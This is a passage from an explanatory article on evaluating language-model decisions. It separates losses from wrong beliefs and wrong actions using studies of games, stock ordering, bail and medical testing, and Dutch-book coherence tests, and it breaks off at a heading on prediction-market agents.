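Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared payoffs under the truth, which comes much closer to the division above. In one of the games in their study, first released in May 2026, a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent who played each with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and the model had to infer the opponent's strategy. The researchers knew that strategy, so they could calculate the expected payoff of three ways of playing:

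- the model's own choices
- the best response to the belief decoded from the model's activations
- the best response to the opponent's true strategy

Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the true strategy scores 100. Acting on its decoded belief would have removed 96.2% of the remaining loss and raised the score to about 97.5. The model therefore lost about 63 points by not acting on that belief and about 2.5 because the belief was wrong. Across the three models, acting on the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of the games. That count includes very small gains, such as when a model already gives the better action a 99% chance. The researchers got the same result when they replaced these probabilities with each model's single most likely action.

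The design of the games partly explains why the belief cost was so small. Every payoff was random, and in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example, A pays 4.2 or 4.4, depending on the opponent's action, and B pays 9.6 or 7.9. In games like this, a belief about the opponent cannot change the best choice, so any loss is an action cost. It would be useful to know how the loss divides between belief cost and action cost in the other half of the games alone.

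The models chose badly partly because they preferred the action labeled A, a preference that had nothing to do with the opponent. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. When the researchers rearranged the labels, the preference followed the letter A rather than the first place in the list. This is a biased decision because the errors lean toward A. When A is the better action, the same preference produces the right choice, whatever the model believes.

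Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. It made the preference for A somewhat weaker.

In another version, the opponent was one of two types, and the models had to combine several steps of inference to tell which. The larger models played a best response most often in the condition where the probes were worst at identifying the type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. A model can score low on beliefs and still play well if its choices don't depend on those beliefs.

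The models in the main experiments had to reply with a single letter. Stronger models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Poker, dice and other hidden-information games

A model can also be bad at both steps. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored each decision that three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters made in five games, including two simple kinds of poker and a one-die version of Liar's Dice. At every turn, they recorded the model's action and then asked it, in a separate call, to estimate the probability of each possible hidden state of the opponent. They compared these estimates with the correct posterior for an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, which the other player cannot exploit.

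They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other. A belief of 1/2 in the standard three-door game is 1/6 away from the correct 2/3. The models' beliefs were 0.250 to 0.288 away from the posterior on average. Giving every possibility the same probability would have been about 0.34 away, but keeping the starting odds and ignoring the opponent's moves would have been only 0.17 to 0.23 away. The models' attempts to learn from those moves therefore moved their beliefs further from the posterior on average. The choice of standard may explain some of this, because three of the four opponents did not play the equilibrium strategy, and a model that understood them correctly could be scored as less accurate.

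The models' actions were the best response to their stated beliefs 39.0% to 52.8% of the time, compared with 36.1% to 37.6% for random choice. Even this small advantage can be a coincidence, because an agent that always takes the same action will agree with its beliefs whenever they happen to favor that action. Equilibrium play changed with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model's action never changed. Where the action mostly did respond to the situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5-14B, 17 above for Mistral-Nemo and 4 below for OLMo-2-13B.

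We can't use these figures to calculate how much payoff the models lost through wrong beliefs and how much through wrong actions. The loss from a wrong belief depends on the payoffs as well as on how far the belief is from the truth, and a count of best responses gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. Kingston and colleagues separately measured the total regret of the actions. OLMo's regret was higher than a random player's in 11 of the 20 pairings of game and opponent, Mistral's in six and Qwen's in one.

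The question about beliefs also described the opponent as unexploitable, while the request for an action did not describe the opponent. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, since a model could reasonably have assumed a weaker opponent when it acted.

### One good action under many beliefs

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, November 2026) describes the converse case, in which a model often had the wrong belief and still acted well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses in every round to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

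The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents. *Tit-for-tat* starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move. *Grim* cooperates until the model defects once and then defects in every round after that. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning to have it pick the opponent's type from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the results at the end of the reasoning.

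| Opponent | Opponent correctly identified | Average probability of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.878 | 0.833 |
| Always defects | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| Random | 0.261 | 0.868 |
| Grim | 0.207 | 0.879 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.514 | 0.352 |

The payoffs explain the result for the random opponent. If an opponent cooperates with probability *x* whatever the model does, defecting earns 1 + 4*x* on average and cooperating earns 3*x*. Defecting earns 1 + *x* more, which is positive for every *x*. If a model mistakes a random opponent for one that always defects or always cooperates, defecting is still the best action under that belief, so the model's belief cost is zero.

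Mistaking the random opponent for tit-for-tat is different, because a model with that belief should cooperate. Against a random opponent, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round and defecting earns 3. A model that believed it faced tit-for-tat and defected anyway would have a belief cost of 1.5 and an action cost of −1.5. These cancel, so it would score the same as a model whose mistake was harmless.

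A model that mistakes tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects can expect to earn 2.7 fewer points. The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/0.3, or 10 points. A model that thinks the opponent always defects will defect throughout, earning 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.3. Reasoning lowered the probability that the model chose the best action against tit-for-tat from 0.713 to 0.352, but hardly changed how often it identified the opponent correctly. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model settled on the wrong opponent, it had picked tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning.

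Some of these misidentifications were not reasoning errors. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects.

The score of 0.879 against Grim is probably too high. The best action is to cooperate until the first defection and to defect from then on. A model that mistakenly defects early will therefore be scored as playing correctly for the rest of the game, although that one move lost it 2.7 points by the same calculation as before. In repeated games, an action's regret has to include its effect on later rounds.

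### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

Agents that choose what evidence to collect can lose by choosing poorly, even if they draw the right conclusion from what they see and act accordingly. This loss does not arise in the three-door game, where contestants do not choose their evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the one that favors red.

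At the start, each button has a 1/4 chance of being the right one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's chance to 37.5%. If the result is green, A's chance falls to 6.25%, and each of the others rises to 31.25%. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is most likely to be right, then name the most likely button at the end. It succeeds 67.8% of the time.

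The researchers divided each player's shortfall into two parts. The *sampling loss* is how far success would fall below 67.8% if a perfect reasoner drew the conclusion from the evidence the player collected. The *inference loss* is how far the player's actual success fell below that perfect reasoner's level. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
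| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The 46 people who completed the experiment were about as successful as the models that reasoned at length. The people collected better evidence than these models but made worse use of it. For the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, it reduced the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0.

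Nobody asked the players for their beliefs, so the inference loss combines belief cost and action cost. A player who names the wrong button may have misjudged the evidence, or may have judged it correctly but named a less likely button. Guiomar and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting a model of behavior to the choices. One parameter describes how a player weighs early against late evidence, and another describes how reliably the player picks the option that the remembered evidence favors. Across the language models, the second parameter alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss. This points toward action cost, but only if the fitted model correctly describes how players form beliefs.

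### Ordering stock when demand is known

In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders stock before knowing how much customers will buy, and cannot sell what is left over. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tests GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on this problem. In one version, each unit sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The prompt includes all of this, so the models don't have to infer the probabilities.

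The solution is another threshold rule. One more unit is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above its cost divided by its price. At a cost of 3 francs, the threshold is 25%, and the best order is 225 units. At 9 francs, the threshold is 75%, and the best order is 75.

The table shows each average order and the expected profit from always ordering that amount, assuming demand is evenly spread from 0 to 300. The figures for people come from an experiment published in 2000.

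| | Order at a cost of 3 (best: 225) | Profit (best: 1,013) | Order at a cost of 9 (best: 75) | Profit (best: 113) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

When the cost tripled, the best order fell by 150 units, but GPT-4 reduced its order by only seven. This error made little difference to its profit at the low cost, but GPT-4 would lose money on average at the high cost. Real losses would be larger, because the orders varied from round to round and the loss in this problem grows with the square of the error.

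Liu and colleagues attribute much of the error to anchoring on average demand, which is about 150. People's orders fit that explanation, since they lie between the average and the best order at both costs. Anchoring does not fully explain the models' orders at the high cost, which were all above 150 even though the best order was far below 150.

If a model accepts the demand figures in the prompt, its belief cost is zero and its whole loss is an action cost. Some replies clearly fit this case. When the prompt included the formula for the best order, GPT-4 wrote in one reply that the formula gave 225, then ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. At a unit cost of 3 francs, that adjustment would lose only about 4.50 francs. GPT-4o followed the formula almost exactly. LLaMA-8B sometimes miscalculated, and the resulting loss is also an action cost because the error occurs in getting from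 the probabilities to the order.

But the models may not have fully accepted the stated demand. After each of 15 rounds, they learned how much customers had wanted to buy. Each figure was an independent draw, so an agent that trusted the prompt had no reason to react to it. Yet in one condition, GPT-4o always moved its next order toward the latest demand after its largest misses, while people did so 16.5% of the time. GPT-4 explained some changes to its orders by citing new trends in demand. An agent that believes demand has shifted has a belief error, even if the prompt described demand correctly.

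These three models were old when the paper appeared in December 2025, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to current models.

### How the belief measure changes the division

An evaluator can calculate regret without knowing what an agent believes, but dividing that regret between a wrong belief and a wrong action depends on how the evaluator measures the belief. Suppose a model states that the other door has a 1/2 chance of hiding the prize, a probe decodes 2/3 from its activations, and the model refuses to pay a fee of 0.1*V to switch. The whole loss of 0.233*V comes from the wrong belief if the evaluator uses the stated probability, but from the wrong action if the evaluator uses the decoded one.

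| Study | Models | Measure of belief | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Probe, plus separate questions | Facts that a classifier can extract, or that the model can report |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | Probe, plus stated beliefs | The same, for the opponent's strategy or hidden information |
| Kingston and colleagues | Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters | Probabilities stated in a separate call | What the model reports under a different description of the opponent |
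| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | One model of 14 billion parameters | Forced choice among five opponents | The type the model would name at that point in its reasoning |
| Guiomar and colleagues | Many, including GPT-5 | None | The correct posterior for the evidence the player saw |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-8B | None | The probabilities given in the prompt |

Probes tend to increase the measured cost of wrong actions, because researchers train them to predict the truth from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses the same information to choose. Sobotka and colleagues found that decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. They argue that failing to use this information is a real weakness because it was available to the model. That is reasonable, but to fix it, a developer still has to find out whether the model forms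 a belief from the information and doesn't act on it, or never forms the belief.

Probing also requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the most capable models do not offer, so most of the evidence that separates belief from action comes from open models with 12 to 70 billion parameters.

An evaluator without that access can put the correct probability in the prompt. If the prompt states that switching wins two times out of three and the model still chooses not to pay 0.1*V*, a miscalculated probability is no longer a good explanation for its choice. The newsvendor experiment is a reason to ask for the probability again after the choice and check that the model's answer still matches the prompt.

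## What can be inferred when outcomes are not observed

When someone asks a chatbot whether to switch doors, the company that runs it may keep only the question and the reply. To calculate the regret of that advice, an evaluator would need four more things that the log may lack:

- the probability behind the model's advice
- the user's payoffs, such as what the car is worth to them
- what the user did after reading the advice
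- the result, including what the other option would have brought

Users may not follow the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people frequently override the recommendations of predictive algorithms. It is unclear whether they do so because they have information the algorithm lacks or because they are biased. If half of the users who are told to stay switch anyway, the advice does half the harm that we would infer from the log.

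*Identification* is the question of whether the available data, even in unlimited quantity, could distinguish one explanation from another. If two explanations predict exactly the same log, a longer log will not help to distinguish them.

### One choice, many explanations

Suppose a model advises a user to stay when switching costs $3,000, and the log does not record what the car is worth to the user. If the model gives the other door a probability *q* and assumes that the car is worth *V*, switching is better by (2*q* − 1)*V* − $3,000. The advice to stay is therefore compatible with all of these combinations:

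| Probability given to the other door | "Stay" is the best advice if the car is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any amount |
| 0.55 | Less than $30,000 |
| 0.6 | Less than $15,000 |
| 2/3 (correct in the standard game) | Less than $9,000 |
| 0.9 | Less than $3,750 |

The model may assign the doors equal chances of winning, or it may assign the correct probability and treat the car as an old one worth $8,000.

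Asking the same question at many fees narrows down the model's belief and the value it places on the car, but doesn't determine either. The highest fee worth paying to switch is (2*q* − 1)*V*. If the model recommends switching at any fee up to $5,000, it may believe that switching wins with probability 2/3 and value the car at $15,000, or believe 0.6 and value it at $25,000, or believe 0.55 and value it at $50,000. Choices at more fees can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same choice at every fee.

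The evaluator can separate the model's probability from the value it places on the car by changing the evidence and keeping the car the same. Suppose the host opens no door and offers to exchange the first door for both of the others, which makes the 2/3 chance of winning by switching easy to see. If the model recommends paying up to $15,000 for this exchange, and we assume it uses the correct probability here, it values the car at $45,000. Its limit of $5,000 in the standard game then implies that it puts the chance of winning by switching at about 0.56. If its limit is $5,000 in both games, it values the car at $15,000 and uses the correct probability in both.

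This works only if the value of the car does not depend on what the host does. That assumption seems safe in a game show, but researchers have to argue for a similar one in other settings.

### Outcomes of options not taken

At the end of a three-door game, the host can open every door, so everyone learns what both choices would have won. Courts and hospitals usually see the result of only one option. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Economists call this the *selective labels* problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addresses it when comparing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions, because the data show crimes only by people whom judges released.

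Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with similar records, releases 70 and detains 30. Of those released, 14 fail to appear in court. If the judge had released all 100, the share failing to appear would have been between 14%, if all 30 detained defendants had appeared, and 44%, if none of them had.

The decisions of a second judge can narrow this range. If the court assigns cases at random, another 100 defendants from the same group should be about equally risky. Suppose the second judge releases 90 of them and 20 of those fail to appear. Anywhere from none to all of the other ten might also have failed to appear, so between 20 and 30 of the 100 would do so if all were released. The same range should hold for the first judge's 100 defendants. Of those the first judge released, 14 failed to appear, which leaves between six and 16 among the 30 detained, or 20% to 53%.

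A similar gap arises when doctors decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack, because nobody knows what an untested patient's result would have been. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm to predict test results, used it only to find groups of patients about whom doctors might have made mistakes, and then looked at what happened to those patients.

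The researchers could see the test results of patients who were tested. Testing as a whole looked worthwhile, at $89,714 per year of life gained, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. For untested patients, the researchers used later events in place of the missing results. In the 30 days after their visit, untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at rates well above the level at which medical guidelines recommend testing. A third of these events led to death.

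Mullainathan and Obermeyer rightly did not simply trust the algorithm's predictions for the untested patients. For some patients, they also had the electrocardiogram, which the doctors had seen but the algorithm had not. Adding it lowered the predicted risk of all the highest-risk untested patients. An evaluator who treated the original predictions as true would have exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

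Staffing provided a further check, because staff on some shifts tested more than staff on others, and patients did not choose their shift. On average, more testing had no statistically significant effect on patients' health. But among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year.

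Finding both over-testing and under-testing also helps to separate beliefs from payoffs. A doctor who earns money from each test has a lower threshold for testing, and will test too many low-risk patients even with accurate beliefs. But that incentive gives the doctor no reason to leave high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude from the untested high-risk patients that doctors misjudge the risk, because in their model doctors with accurate beliefs may test too much but never too little.

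### A test for systematic prediction mistakes

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out what researchers must assume to draw this kind of conclusion. His main example is again bail. He allows a judge to have unknown payoffs and to learn things in the courtroom that nobody records. He then asks whether any combination of payoffs and private information could explain the judge's decisions if the judge's beliefs were accurate.

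A judge who weighs the harm of a missed court date against the harm of an unnecessary detention will release defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detain those above it. In any group of defendants, average risk must then be at or below the threshold among those released and at or above it among those detained. The test relies on this ordering, which holds even when the judge has private information that affects whom they release.

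The same must hold between groups if the judge applies the same threshold to both. Suppose none of the 100 defendants above had missed a court date before. At most 53% of those detained would have failed to appear. The judge also releases some people who have missed court dates before, and 60% of them fail to appear. The judge could have done better by releasing more of the first group and fewer of the second. Rambachan calls this a *misranking*, and a judge with accurate beliefs cannot produce it by applying a single threshold.

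To reach that conclusion, a researcher needs two assumptions:

- **Some recorded characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's payoffs.** In the example, a history of missed court dates may change how risky a defendant seems, but not how bad it is to detain that person unnecessarily. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*.
- **There is a limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been.** Random assignment of judges can provide one, as in the calculation above.

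Rambachan proves that the test has no power if either the exclusion restriction or the limit on the missing outcomes is absent. Without the restriction, every characteristic can affect payoffs, so the judge may just be more lenient toward people with missed court dates. Without the limit, the judge may have known that all 30 detained defendants would have failed to appear. A misranking in the data shows that accurate beliefs and the exclusion restriction cannot both hold, so a researcher who doubts the restriction can attribute the misranking to its failure instead of to the judge's beliefs.

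The size of a misranking also sets a minimum on the loss it causes. Rambachan assigns each group a loss and requires the two losses in every misranked pair to add up to at least the gap between the groups' rates. A *linear program*, a standard method for optimizing a weighted sum under such constraints, then finds the lowest average loss. In the example, the gap is 60% minus 53.3%, or 0.067. If the two groups are equally large and there are no other misrankings, the judge loses at least 0.033 per case, on a scale where the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1.

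We can infer something about the direction of the belief error from this method, but less about its level. Suppose the true risk is 80% in one group and 20% in another. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so they differ by a factor of 16. If a judge believes the risks are 67% and 33%, the odds differ by a factor of only four, so the judge's beliefs respond too little to the difference between the groups. But the odds also differ by a factor of four if a judge believes the risks are 75% and 43%. The data cannot distinguish these two judges, because overestimating everyone's risk has the same effect on decisions as caring more about missed court dates.

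### Judges in New York City

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The main sample has 569,256 cases. He tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. They released 73.6% of their defendants.

Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have left about four cases in each group, so Rambachan trained an algorithm on people released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. He then looked for misrankings between the levels. The table shows what share of the 25 judges failed this test under different assumptions about which characteristics could affect the judges' payoffs.

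| Characteristics that may affect payoffs | Judges who failed | After correcting for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction makes it unlikely that even one judge failed by chance, so the last column is a conservative minimum. The published result that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct is based on this column, and the 20% refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. Even discrimination by race and age, in any form, could not explain these judges' decisions.

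Wherever the data indicated the direction of the errors, the judges' beliefs differed too little between the riskiest and the safest defendants. For every judge who failed, the largest ranking error involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

The limits on the missing outcomes depend on defendants being randomly assigned to judges. Rambachan checked whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants. He found no sign of this in the sample as a whole, but he found some sign of it among young black defendants. This is a weakness because most of the largest misrankings involved black defendants. He got similar results when he limited the missing outcomes in a different way.

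He also calculated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Replacing them only for the riskiest and safest defendants never made the worst-case result worse, and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants made it up to 25% worse for some ways of weighing detentions against missed court dates. This may be because the judges had useful private information about medium-risk defendants, or payoffs close to the ones in the calculation.

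### Replaying a deployed model's inputs

Some of these difficulties are much smaller for a language model. A judge may notice a defendant's manner or hear something from a relative, but a model receives its information about a case as input. If the log contains the whole input, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, files and search results, the evaluator can see all the information about the case that the model received.

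The evaluator can also run the model again on the same input, which nobody can do with a judge. Rerunning a question about the doors with a fee of $2,000 instead of $3,000, or with a different host, shows how the fee and the host affect the advice. The evaluator does not need to find two similar cases or rely on a court having assigned them at random.

Replaying can also recover the missing probability, to the extent that a stated probability represents the model's belief. Asking people for their probabilities can affect what they do next, but an evaluator can avoid this with a model by asking for the probability in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did.

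The replay has to reproduce the original conditions. If the company has updated the model, or if a web search now returns different pages, the new answer may not explain the old one. Many models' outputs are also partly random, so the evaluator needs several replays to estimate how often the model gives each recommendation.

Recording the input does not make the exclusion restriction true. The evaluator can write payoffs into the prompt, but the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment kept answering when the stated penalties made that a bad choice. A medical model might recommend a test more readily for a child because it treats a missed illness as worse in a child than in an adult. An evaluator who assumed equal payoffs for all ages would mistake this for an overestimate of the child's risk. A safer comparison keeps the patient's age the same and changes a detail that is relevant only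 to the probability, such as the result of an earlier blood test.

Replaying also can't show what happened to the user, or what would have happened after different advice, so the sufficiency test, which needs outcomes, can't be used either. Just as some courts assign cases to judges at random, a company could randomly assign similar requests to two versions of its model and follow up with the users. If one version recommends a medical test more often, the results of those extra tests limit how many illnesses the other version could have missed.

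### From bounds on payoffs to bounds on loss

An evaluator who knows both the correct probability and the model's can bound the loss with even a rough knowledge of the payoffs. For example, a model might give the other door a chance of 1/2 in the standard game and recommend staying whenever switching costs anything. A user who follows this advice loses *V*/3 − *c* on average if the fee *c* is below *V*/3, and nothing otherwise.

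| What the evaluator knows | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The fee is between 0.1*V* and 0.2*V* | Between 0.133*V* and 0.233*V* |
| The fee is between 0.2*V* and 0.4*V* | Between 0 and 0.133*V* |
| The fee is above *V*/3 | 0 |
| The fee is $3,000 and the car is worth $20,000 to $40,000 | Between $3,667 and $10,333 |

In the first and last rows, the evaluator can be sure the advice is harmful without knowing the exact payoffs. In the second row, the advice may be harmless.

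Uncertainty about what users do widens the range. In the last row, suppose that between 50% and 90% of users follow the advice and the rest switch, and that the car is worth the same to all of them. Users then lose between $1,833 and $9,300 on average.

Checking only the two ends of a range of payoffs can miss wrong decisions in between. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, but a model estimates 5%. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is *r* times the harm of treating a healthy one, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + *r*). The model applies this threshold to its own estimate, so it wrongly advises against treatment when *r* is between 9 and 19. The expected loss is then 0.1*r* − 0.9, in units of the harm from treating a healthy patient.

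| Range for *r* | Loss per patient |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 0 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 8 to 30 | 0 to 1.0 |

The loss is zero at both ends of the last range, 8 and 30. At 8, neither probability justifies treatment, and at 30 both do. The largest loss occurs just below 19, where the treatment is valuable but the model's estimate is slightly too low to justify it. An evaluator who tried only 8 and 30 would conclude that the belief error caused no loss.

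These calculations require the correct probability. It is known for puzzles and for medical cases with good statistics, but not for many of the questions people ask deployed models.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

An evaluator without an answer key can still check whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities are coherent exactly when they are safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that would make anyone offering those odds lose money whatever happens.

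Suppose that, in separate conversations, a model gives the first door a 1/2 chance of having the car and the other closed door a 2/3 chance. The car must be behind one of them, so the two chances should add up to 1. At the prices these chances imply, a trader can sell the model a ticket on each door that pays 50 cents if the car is there. The trader collects 25 cents and 33.3 cents, pays out 50 cents on the winning ticket, and keeps 8.3 cents wherever the car is.

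Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit of this kind. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model states for event *i*. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j*, and 0 if not. The trader buys *b*ᵢ tickets on each event, with a negative number for a sale, and earns

Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

under outcome *j*. The trader chooses the bets to make the lowest of these earnings as high as possible, and may bet at most one unit in total, counting purchases and sales alike. This is a linear program too. The computer looks for the highest number *z* such that the trader earns at least *z* under every outcome.

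Their worked example comes from a forecast of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave these probabilities:

- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays what the trader owes. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps about 0.011.

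Andrews and Sarkar used 100 *stock-days*, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. For each one, they gave 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, one event per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, at about 0.0021 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. Rounding the probabilities to four decimal places could account for no more than 0.00005 of the profit.

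The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. This result comes from 15 models on one kind of question, and it does not show that making a model more coherent would improve its accuracy to the same degree.

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its incoherence was not mainly random noise. It became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one conversation, the incoherence almost disappeared.

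The method also works for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. For stock returns two, five and ten years after the original dates, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. An evaluator could apply the method to a log of single questions by replaying each one with related questions, for example asking in one conversation whether an event will happen and in another whether it will not.

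### What incoherence reveals about belief errors

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, which is useful when there are no outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar prove that it equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the door example, the smallest adjustment lowers both probabilities by 1/12, to 5/12 and 7/12, which matches the trader's profit of 1/12 of a dollar, or 8.3 cents.

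The correct probabilities are always coherent, so the model must be wrong about at least one event by at least the amount of the profit. Nobody knows the correct probabilities of stock returns, but Mistral Small 3.2's largest error among the 14 probabilities must have been at least 19.9 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS-120B, the minimum is only 0.2 points, so its probabilities could be nearly right or badly wrong.

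The profit does not show which probability is wrong. In the door example, the 2/3 is correct and only the 1/2 is wrong. A profit of zero also does not rule out a belief error. A model that gives each closed door a chance of 1/2 is wrong but coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that even a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Coherence does not guarantee good choices either. With a fee of 0.1*V* for switching, the coherent model, which assigns a 1/2 chance of winning to both staying and switching, recommends staying. This yields 0.233*V* less on average than switching. The incoherent model, which assigns 1/2 to staying and 2/3 to switching, correctly recommends switching, because the extra 1/6 chance of winning is worth more than the fee.

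There is a general argument that removing incoherence helps. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a known result that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves the Brier score whatever happens. Distance here means the sum of the squared changes. For the two doors, the nearest coherent probabilities are again 5/12 and 7/12, and the sums of the squared errors are:

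| Where the car is | Before: 1/2 and 2/3 | After: 5/12 and 7/12 |
|---|---|---|
| First door | 0.694 | 0.681 |
| Other door | 0.361 | 0.347 |

The correction improves the total score but not every decision. A model that compares the two doors will pay up to *V*/6 to switch, with or without the correction. The correction is harmful if someone offers a ticket on the other door for 60 cents. With the original 2/3, the model would buy the ticket, which is worth 66.7 cents on average, but with the corrected 7/12 it would refuse.

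Dragonevskiy also trained small models to resist a trader who bets against them. The training reduced the trader's profit from bets on statements and their negations by a factor of about 100, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model that gives every statement and its negation a chance of 1/2 is coherent on such pairs but useless as a forecaster. Adding a calibration requirement prevented this. Almost no incoherence remained in a larger model with seven billion parameters, but that model was also close to fully confident on most items. Dragonevskiy regards part of this apparent coherence as a failure.

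### Whether incoherence costs anything

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, doubt that incoherence harms people much in practice. They searched for evidence of *money pumps*, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and keeps paying to trade one for another. In 107 articles, they found no one whom others had continually exploited in this way.

They also looked at preference reversals, such as choosing one lottery over another but putting a higher price on the other. Of 1,036 articles, only four had tested whether a reversal cost the person money. In all four, people learned quickly when a trader exploited them. In one, a third of the choices were reversals at first, but fewer than 5% were after nine rounds. In another, reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades.

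Arkes and colleagues think it matters more whether beliefs fit the world than whether they are coherent. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. The South African government held a similar belief, and researchers estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused about 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, but would have supported the treatment.

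The lack of documented losses is only partly reassuring, since so few studies looked for them. The explanation that people learn to avoid losses may also not apply to language models, because a model that answers each user in a new conversation retains nothing from earlier losses unless its developer retrains it or gives it a memory. A trader could also use software to put thousands of related questions to the same model and pick out the worst inconsistencies.

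Inconsistent probabilities lose money only if someone can bet at the model's odds. Nobody can trade on the stock forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, so the profits there measure inconsistency, not money that anyone lost. For a user who asks one question and makes one decision, the harm depends on whether that probability is on the wrong side of the user's threshold.

### Agents that trade in prediction markets

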